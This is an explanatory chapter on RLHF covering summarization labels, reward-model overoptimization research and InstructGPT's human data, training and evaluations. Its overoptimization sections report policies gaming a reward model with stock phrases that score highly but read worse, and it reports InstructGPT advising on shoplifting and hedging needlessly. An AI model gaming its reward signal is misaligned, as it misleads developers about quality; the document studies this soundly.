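As in 2019, the first three sentences of the article beat everything else. This time the researchers checked whether the labelers were taking a shortcut by reading 20 cases in which a labeler had strongly preferred the opening sentences to the reference. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because the news site had written it for readers who could see the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article. The preference that had looked like careless labeling in 2019 was therefore at least partly a reasonable response to poor references.

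### What the labels cost

The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues give no total in dollars, but they say that the expense ruled out one important test: spending the same labeler time on high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuning a model on those. Their study therefore compares the judgments of trained, paid labelers with free summaries by strangers. It shows that preference labels add a lot to found demonstrations. It leaves open whether they would add as much to demonstrations produced with equal care. (The team published the comparisons, and researchers were still reusing them in 2026.)

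### Training too hard against the reward model

To find out how far they could optimize a policy before the reward model's scores became useless, the team froze an earlier reward model that had been trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They then trained policies against it, varying $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. The final KL divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 with $\beta = 0.10$ and 19 with $\beta = 0.05$, and it reached 250 for the most extreme policy.

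Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the Reddit references. Light training improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With further training, the labelers' preference for them fell well below the prediction, and eventually summaries with higher scores were worse. When a 28-year-old posted to ask whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, the extreme policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a rent dispute used many of the same phrases, such as "reasonable compromise offer???", and ended with pleas for help. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. The reward model had presumably learned that good summaries mention the problem, what the person has tried and what they want, and the policy found stock phrases that signaled all three.

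No labeler had judged text like this before the reward model was trained, so nothing in the labels marked it as bad. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the Reddit references. A fixed set of labels could guide the policy to roughly the level of the best human examples, but scores beyond that were guesses. The remedy was to label the new text, and about two thirds of the last batch of comparisons included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model. The final policies, trained on the updated reward model, stopped at divergences of 18 and 14. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* later reported that in settings such as summarization, the divergence typically reaches about 10 before true quality starts to fall.

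### Measuring overoptimization

Plotting this decline accurately takes far more judgments than researchers can afford to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then trained a policy against a proxy with no KL penalty. The gold model could then score the policy at every stage at almost no cost.

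For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The constant $a$ describes how quickly training helps at first, and $b$ how strongly it backfires later. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, values chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20 and is back to zero at about 150. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could go further before its quality fell.

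More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The limit was the information in the labels rather than the amount of training, since four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons was substantially better.

The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard than it is usually described as being. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold score than those trained without it. The penalty only stopped policies earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

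They also think quality falls instead of leveling off mainly because the policy starts producing text unlike the reward model's training data. On such text, patterns such as "longer answers are better" stop holding. Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If a proxy's score were true quality plus independent random noise, and both varied equally, half of every rise in the score would be real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem persists without a separate reward model. The same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

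The gold model makes these measurements possible, but its labels are correct by definition. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens when labelers misjudge an answer or follow the wrong standard, as they did in 2019.

### More labels or newer ones

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If the constants stay the same in every round, dividing the training into $k$ rounds with a new reward model each time adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gain. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds with small models and simulated labelers. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, and training each new reward model on the combined labels from all rounds worked best. For most methods the gains shrank after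 three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

For a fixed set of labels, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The reasoning is similar to that for picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9. Beyond a certain point, extra training is wasted or harmful without more labels. Doubling the labels justifies only about 0.7 more divergence.

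The experiments varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, all labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and it explained 99% of the variation in the best gain that the smallest reward models achieved. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The theory assumes the pairs are chosen before anyone knows which answers are good, so it does not cover labels collected on an improving policy. Aouad and colleagues leave that case, and tests with human labels, to future work.

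## InstructGPT: how the human data was collected and used

For summarization, OpenAI could take its demonstrations from Reddit. For its next project, InstructGPT, it wanted a model that carries out whatever request a user types, so it paid people to write the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The stages were the same as in the summarization work, but besides training a first model, the demonstrations affected which prompts OpenAI could collect, which answers the labelers ranked, and how reinforcement learning ran.

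### Forty labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The same team wrote demonstrations, ranked answers and did the main evaluations. OpenAI screened candidates with a test that focused on sensitive material, because users' prompts could be about violence, sex or politics. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers to the same prompts, and wrote replies to a few prompts that needed tact. The researchers had also done the flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates whose choices agreed with their own about 75% of the time. They graded the written replies from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6.

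Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographics. It did not apply the cutoffs strictly and made the final selection partly by judgment. The models then learned the preferences of these labelers, who came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia.

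The researchers kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with the labelers. They trained new labelers, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In the instructions, they asked labelers to work out what the user wanted, even from an indirect prompt, and to skip a prompt if its purpose was too unclear. Labelers had to guess to some extent, since they had not written the users' prompts and could not see what they were for.

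While labelers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang et al. attribute this answer to the priority on helpfulness in the training data.

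Labelers were also told to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which may be why the finished model sometimes hedged when there was nothing to be uncertain about. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that labelers favored hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

### Prompts from labelers, then from customers

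OpenAI needed prompts that contained instructions, and at first it had few. Customers reached GPT-3 through the company's API, a paid service for developers, and they usually typed the beginning of a text for the model to continue, such as the first two entries in a list of baby names. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts as well as the answers, and they did so in three ways:

- **Plain:** the labeler invented any task, as long as the tasks varied.
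- **Few-shot:** the labeler wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as an instruction to judge the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets and their correct labels.
- **User-based:** the labeler wrote a prompt to fit a use that someone had described when applying for access to the API. To keep the applicants anonymous, another labeler had first reduced their descriptions to vague, general tasks.

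Labelers' work on a few-shot prompt could yield several training examples. Five labeled tweets, for example, give five training examples, each of which shows the model four labeled tweets and has it label the remaining one. The number of demonstrations therefore overstates how much independent writing went into them. Many were also very short, with a median of 18 tokens for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. All the demonstrations, including those set aside for validation, total only about 620,000 tokens.

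OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on such demonstrations and put the resulting model on its API in January 2021, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers could try this early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with prompts. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. Because the model accepted instructions, customers began to send them, and their prompts became the main source for the later stages.

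The researchers used only Playground prompts, not those from customers' finished products, because informed consent was easier to obtain there. They removed prompts with the same long opening, took at most about 200 per customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. They put all of each customer's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the final evaluation used requests from customers whose prompts had not been used in training.

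This gave three training sets:

| Training set | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Human work on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Labelers wrote the prompts for 89% of the demonstrations, although OpenAI's announcement describes the demonstrations as answers to customers' prompts. Customers' prompts do account for 80% of the rankings. The model learned from the rankings which answers people prefer, and the rankings also brought in more of the requests that customers actually made. Of the prompts in the ranking data, 46% were requests to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas.

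### Sixteen passes over the demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the demonstrations. The models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after only one epoch, which developers usually take as a sign to stop because the model has started to memorize its training data. The team continued because the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers both kept improving.

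The two measures can diverge because the loss depends on the exact wording of a demonstration, while people judge whether an answer is good. Suppose two words fit equally well at some point in an answer, and labelers use each half the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the average penalty rises to 1.52, although the model still writes a suitable word every time. The same training may have made the model better at doing what the prompt asks, but that improvement has little effect on the loss. Ouyang et al. report the divergence without explaining it, so this is only a likely reason.

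The team chose the final SFT models by their reward model scores, which had predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Because the reward model was trained on rankings, the rankings influenced the SFT models, even though those models were trained only on demonstrations. Some of the rise in scores may come from choosing models by those scores, but the human ratings are separate evidence that the extra epochs helped.

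Newer studies disagree about how far this generalizes. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two recent base models on demonstrations of long step-by-step reasoning. With the total number of updates fixed, many passes over few examples worked better than few passes over many. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) adapted models to four business tasks, such as leasing and customer support. It found no gain in quality after about two epochs, and the models became worse at following general instructions. A model that repeats a narrow task can lose more general skills, whereas InstructGPT's demonstrations covered many different instructions. That may explain the difference, although the models and the origins of the data also differed.

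### Ranking the answers

A labeler saw a prompt with four to nine answers, rated each one from 1 to 7, and noted specific faults, such as failing to do the task or giving harmful advice. The labeler then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. Most of the answers came from models trained on demonstrations (SFT models), and some came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. The demonstrations therefore helped determine which answers labelers compared. If the SFT models never produced a certain kind of answer, the rankings could provide little information about it.

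Labelers who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same companies, without a screening test, only to evaluate the models. This group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The screening test therefore doesn't seem to have made labelers more consistent with each other, but its purpose was to find people who handled sensitive text well and agreed with the researchers. The second group may also have had easier comparisons, because evaluations can compare GPT-3's answers with those of much better models. Ouyang et al. do not say whether both groups judged the same answers.

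To limit costs, usually only one person ranked each set of answers. Reward models were therefore compared with individual labelers' choices, which limits how accurate they can appear. If every pair were equally controversial, 72.6% agreement between labelers would mean that about 84% of them made the majority choice, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would match a single label 84% of the time. If labelers were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same model would match only 73%. In one test, reward models matched 72.4% of new choices by labelers whose other choices they had been trained on. That is well short of the best possible result in the first case but close to it in the second.

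### From rankings to a reward model

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With 33,207 prompts, the rankings contain between 0.2 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties, which the team dropped. The team asked for rankings because they reduce the amount of reading. A labeler reads nine texts to rank nine answers, but would have to read 72 to judge the 36 pairs separately.

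The pairs from one prompt are not independent pieces of evidence, however. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model met the same answer up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted. They therefore kept all pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses before updating the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)$$

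The sum runs over all pairs in the ranking, with $y_w$ the answer that the labeler ranked higher and $y_l$ the one ranked lower. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight; otherwise a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four. The method also takes less compute, since the reward model processes each answer only once to score all its pairs. The researchers put 64 prompts in each batch and made one pass over the data, which comes to about 520 updates. A second pass would have caused overfitting, whereas the SFT models benefited from 16 epochs.

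Splitting a ranking into pairs uses the data somewhat less efficiently than modeling the whole ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Ziegler and colleagues' four-way loss covers only the first choice. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that both methods approach the correct scores as data accumulates, but with plenty of data, estimates from the whole ranking vary less. The proof assumes that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. InstructGPT's reward model could also learn new features, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

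OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower loss but were less stable to train. The preprint's main text describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, while the conference version instead gives GPT-3 as the starting point. According to the preprint's more precise appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model that the team had fine-tuned on public datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension, "mostly for historical reasons". Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results. The labelers' demonstrations therefore did not contribute to the reward model's initial weights, although the usual diagram of RLHF suggests that they did.

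### What reinforcement learning took from the demonstrations

The researchers also trained a separate starting model for the policy instead of using the 16-epoch SFT model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for two epochs on the same demonstrations, mixed with 10% pretraining text. They had tried one and two epochs with different amounts of pretraining text, and the 10% mixture did best, although these choices did not affect the results much. They do not explain why they used so few epochs. One possible reason is that a model becomes more certain of its wording with each pass, so its answers to a prompt vary less and reinforcement learning has fewer distinct answers to select from. Because the policy had a separate starting model, the paper's comparisons between SFT and InstructGPT models do not show the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

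The two-epoch model also served as the reference model for the KL penalty. In the notation used earlier, training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

where $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer and $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The first bracket is the usual score minus the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$. At that setting, the policy loses one point of reward only when its log ratio reaches 50, so the penalty is mild. With no penalty, or with one a hundred times as strong, people rated the answers poorly.

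The last term is ordinary next-token training, which the researchers added because reinforcement learning had worsened the models' performance on public benchmarks. Its weight was $\gamma = 27.8$, and the policy trained on eight pretraining passages for every answer it wrote, which doubled the training time. A stronger KL penalty did not restore benchmark performance, even with GPT-3 as the reference model, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining passages cover text of all kinds.

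During training, the policy wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt. Labelers had ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 answers for the reward model, so it scored about as many answers as it had learned from. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the policy wrote far more texts than there were labels.

The demonstrations' average score is also the zero point of the reward scale, so the reward model rates any answer that scores above 0 as better than the average demonstration. Hugging Face set the zero point the same way in its reproduction of the summarization work. For one Reddit post, the human summary scored −1.7, the SFT model's summary −3.4, and the PPO-trained model's summary 2.9.

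The zero point matters more if some answers get a fixed score. Hugging Face gave −1 to any summary that the model failed to end properly. How severe this penalty is depends on the scores of other summaries, which depend on where the demonstrations put the zero. Ouyang et al. do not mention such a rule for InstructGPT.

OpenAI wrote that it trained the models it put on its API in January 2022 on the same human data as the models in the paper, but by a slightly different method. It later disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002, one of its API models, by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, so the top-rated answers also served as demonstrations.

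### One prompt through all three steps

One of the labelers' prompts defined serendipity and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 continued with three more definitions, each followed by the same request, and never wrote the sentence. The labeler's demonstration was "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity."

At the start of supervised fine-tuning, the model might give "Running" a probability of 0.001 as the opening word, for a penalty of 6.9. Raising the probability to 0.01 lowers the penalty to 4.6. The model does not need to become certain of "Running", because many other openings would work. Together with thousands of other demonstrations, this example more usefully teaches the model to follow such a request with a sentence rather than another copy of the request.

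For the ranking step, suppose a labeler then sees four new answers. These answers and the numbers from here on are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Labeler's rank | Score | Correction to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding my ring while I looked for my keys was pure serendipity. | 1 | 0.9 | +0.16 |
| Serendipity brought them together. | 2 | 0.4 | +0.07 |
| Serendipity is a happy accident. | 3 | −0.2 | −0.005 |
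| Serendipity means good luck. Use the word in a sentence. | 4 | 0.1 | −0.22 |

The reward model orders five of the six pairs correctly, but it scores the answer that repeats the request above the plain definition. That pair has the largest loss, 0.85, and the average over all six is 0.50. The last column shows the direction and relative size of the change to each score that would reduce this average. The largest change lowers the score of the repeated request, which lost all three comparisons. The score of the plain definition hardly changes, because the effect of its win over the repeated request almost balances the effect of its losses to the two better answers.

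The reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts, so suppose a customer later sends the same request. The policy generates "By serendipity, I missed my train and met an old friend on the next one." The reward model scores this answer 1.1. The answer is about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so the log ratio is 5 and the KL penalty is 0.1, which leaves a reward of 1.0.

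The network that predicts rewards for PPO starts as a copy of the reward model. If it predicted 0.6 and the answer received 1.0, the answer did better than expected by 0.4, so PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely. InstructGPT set a limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, so once a token's probability rises from 10% to 12%, this update no longer pushes it higher. If the policy had written the plain definition and received a reward of 0.2, PPO would have made those tokens less likely. In the same update, the policy also trains on pretraining text.

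The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT answered the labeler's prompt by restating the definition and then giving an example in which a woman named Lori moves to a new city and finds the perfect marketing job by chance.

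## InstructGPT: what demonstrations and rankings each added

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the team chose as its baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a good prompt did better, the SFT model did better again, and InstructGPT, which had also learned from rankings, did best.

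Prompted GPT-3 shows how much a user could gain without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a customer's request so that GPT-3 would treat the request as an instruction. The team used the text that the reward model scored highest.

### How large the steps were

In direct comparisons between models of 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers at these rates:

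| Compared with | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% |
| SFT model | 73.4% |

Labelers preferred the SFT model to prompted GPT-3 when they compared the two directly, although the last two figures seem to imply that the demonstrations helped no more than an hour's search for a prompt. Chance may explain the discrepancy, since the margins of error are 4 points for the 71% and 2 points for the 73.4%.

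The first test used prompts that customers had written for early InstructGPT models. This put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

Labelers even preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They were judging whether an answer did what the customer had asked, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. GPT-3 was still more capable on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, it chose the right continuation 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the small InstructGPT. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, GPT-3 scored 64 and the small InstructGPT scored 45.

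The 73.4% win rate over the SFT model is the best measure of what the rankings added, but it includes other changes. Labelers had written the prompts for most of the SFT model's demonstrations, whereas InstructGPT practiced on customers' prompts during reinforcement learning, and the test prompts also came from customers. InstructGPT also started from a different fine-tuned model. (The pretraining text mixed into its training made little difference to labelers' preferences.)

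Length may also have affected the InstructGPT win rates. In a separate test of offensive language, the SFT model's answers were the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that some were very short or degenerate. Labelers in the summarization project preferred longer texts, so Stiennon and colleagues adjusted their win rates for length, but the InstructGPT win rates have no such adjustment.

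### Comparison with public instruction data

Demonstrations were expensive, so OpenAI also tested whether existing public datasets could replace them. It fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from the T0 collection. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. In comparisons with the SFT model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%.

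The SFT model learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Over 16 passes through them, it saw about 200,000 examples, while the FLAN and T0 versions each saw 896,000. More public data would probably not have closed the performance gap, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. It is also hard for public datasets to match the variety of what real users type.

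Both explanations concern the prompts, so the comparison can't show that human-written answers are better. The answers also differed. The right response to a FLAN example may be the single word "positive", which does little to teach a model to write an advertisement, whereas labelers wrote the demonstrations in the style of a helpful assistant. The same team of labelers then judged the models. To isolate the value of human writing, an experiment would have to keep the prompts fixed and change only who answers them. Self-Instruct gives some reason to doubt that human writing was essential, since training on instructions and answers generated by GPT-3 brought a model close to an early InstructGPT on unseen tasks.

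The comparison also shows that win rates don't add up neatly. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its 73.4% against the SFT model is a score gap of 1.01, and the SFT model's 70.2% against FLAN is a gap of 0.86. Together they predict

$$\sigma(1.01 + 0.86) = 0.87$$

The observed rate is 9 points lower, which is more than its 4-point margin of error. One likely reason is that the score gap varies from prompt to prompt. All three models may do equally well on easy prompts, and averaging these with harder ones pulls the overall win rate toward 50%. A single score per model is therefore only a rough summary of how labelers ranked the models.

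### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Customers sometimes asked for an answer based only on text they supplied, such as a summary. On these closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on neither the demonstrations nor the rankings, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

TruthfulQA comes closer to separating them. It has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Models trained to grade the answers gave these results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

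| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| SFT model | 52% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% |

By this measure, demonstrations taught the model to avoid false statements, often by saying little, and the large gain in true and informative answers came with the rankings. But two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that the automatic grading overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. Human graders also found an improvement, which the InstructGPT paper describes as small in one place and as roughly a doubling in another. They rated the smallest InstructGPT slightly below GPT-3 of the same size, although the automatic grading had put it ahead on true and informative answers. It is therefore more certain that the large model improved than how much it improved.

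Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, versus 0.29 for GPT-3. One would expect this from a model trained to follow instructions by labelers who had to put helpfulness first.

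To measure bias, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and calculated how evenly the model divided its probability between them. They expressed this as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.72 bits for a split of 80% to 20%. On the Winogender set, which tests gender and occupations, GPT-3 averaged 0.74, the SFT model 0.50 and InstructGPT 0.74. Demonstrations made the model's probabilities less even, and the complete training removed the effect. About half of that recovery came from the pretraining text, since the version trained without it reached 0.62. Low entropy does not always mean stereotyping, because a model that gives "she" a high probability for mechanics also scores low.

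### Losses on public benchmarks

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks, a decline researchers call the alignment tax. If the decline is large, developers have a reason to prefer the model without this training. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contains no worked examples. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between rows.

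| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RL without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

On SQuAD and translation, most of the loss came with reinforcement learning, and adding pretraining text recovered much of it. On DROP, the SFT model had already lost nearly 12 points before reinforcement learning, and the pretraining text recovered little. With four worked examples in the prompt, however, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3. The model had evidently kept the ability, though the demonstrations may have changed how it responded to an unfamiliar format.

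How well the fix worked also depended on how long training ran. The 1.3-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP early in reinforcement learning, but when the team doubled the length of training, it finished slightly below GPT-3.

The alignment tax persists in newer methods. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to look for its cause in the preference labels. They identified two warning signs in a pair of answers. The first is that the reference model already assigns one answer a much higher probability per token than the other. If that is the chosen answer, further training teaches little but still changes the model. If it is the rejected answer, reversing the preference takes a large change. The second sign is a big difference in length. DPO adds up log ratios over all tokens,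 so the longer answer can dominate the update whatever its quality.

Kim and colleagues sorted pairs by each sign and trained on one group at a time. Average benchmark performance fell by 0.08 points with the group where the reference model had the weakest prior preference, and by 0.84 points with a group where its prior preference was much stronger. Both groups improved the model's accuracy on new preference labels by 3.3 points. These losses are small compared with those in the table, but the difference between them suggests that some of the alignment tax brings no gain in preference accuracy, and that developers can reduce it by leaving out certain labels.

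### Bringing out existing abilities

InstructGPT's training needed little compute compared with GPT-3's. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60, about 12 times as much. Together, the two steps used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. These figures cover single training runs and exclude earlier experiments and the labelers' time.

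OpenAI argued that so little training could teach few new abilities and mostly "unlocks" those GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT's behavior outside its training data supports this view. More than 96% of the data was in English, and very little involved code. Yet when someone asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 continued with more story assignments. A similar request in Swedish produced a story mostly in English. The model had learned to carry out the request but not always to notice the language it came in. (The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how often it occurs.)

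InstructGPT also did poorly on some kinds of prompts that were rare in its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of training prompts with false premises. The model did worse, too, when a request combined several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

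### Whose preferences the model learned

The training data reflected the views of several groups, including the labelers. Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of the respondents, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

The researchers shaped these judgments through their instructions and their answers to labelers' questions. They suspect, for example, that their instructions caused the finished model's needless hedging. A different team following the same instructions might have produced the same fault.

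Customers determined which requests were used to train the model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Customers' interests could also differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps users on its site as long as possible, but the users may not want that.

Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests to see whether the model had learned only the preferences of its own labelers. In one, people who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. In the other, the team divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of labelers they had not learned from and 72.4% of the choices of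 labelers they had, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The tests rule out a model that merely suits a few individuals, but they are much weaker evidence about the wider public. The new evaluators came from the same two hiring companies, and all five groups in the second test had passed the same screening and received the same guidance. Average accuracy also hides disagreement on rare topics. Only about 1% of the ranked prompts asked for a moral judgment, so a reward model that guessed on all of them would lose only about a quarter of a percentage point in overall accuracy.

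Later work on other reward models found that they consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

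That result is hard to interpret, because a reward model may score a survey answer highly for its wording rather than its content. Elle also found that some of the models favored stereotyped answers in tests of social bias, though the stereotypes varied between models. Adding instructions to the prompt did not remove the biases. A reward model can therefore predict labels well on average and still serve some groups better than others.

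### Collecting preferences from more people

One way to broaden the pool is to let anyone vote. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that the French government opened in October 2024. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one. The site then names the models and estimates how much electricity they used. By February 7, 2026, it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the material was in French, compared with 1.5% in one of the best-known open collections of this kind.

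Unlike OpenAI's labelers, these voters judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they meant, and no researcher has told them what to value. But they also have no training, and some may vote without reading both answers. The site requires no account, which makes it easy to use, but it also collects no demographic data, so researchers can't tell whom the votes represent or correct for missing groups. Termignon and colleagues expect visitors to be more interested in AI than the general public, and the site's use in schools may explain why education and science account for almost a third of the topics. People also avoid confidential work questions because the government may publish what they type.

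The data's use for training is also limited. The government releases it under an open license, but people may use answers from proprietary models and some open ones only for analysis and evaluation. About a third of the 25 people who answered a survey had used the data to train models.

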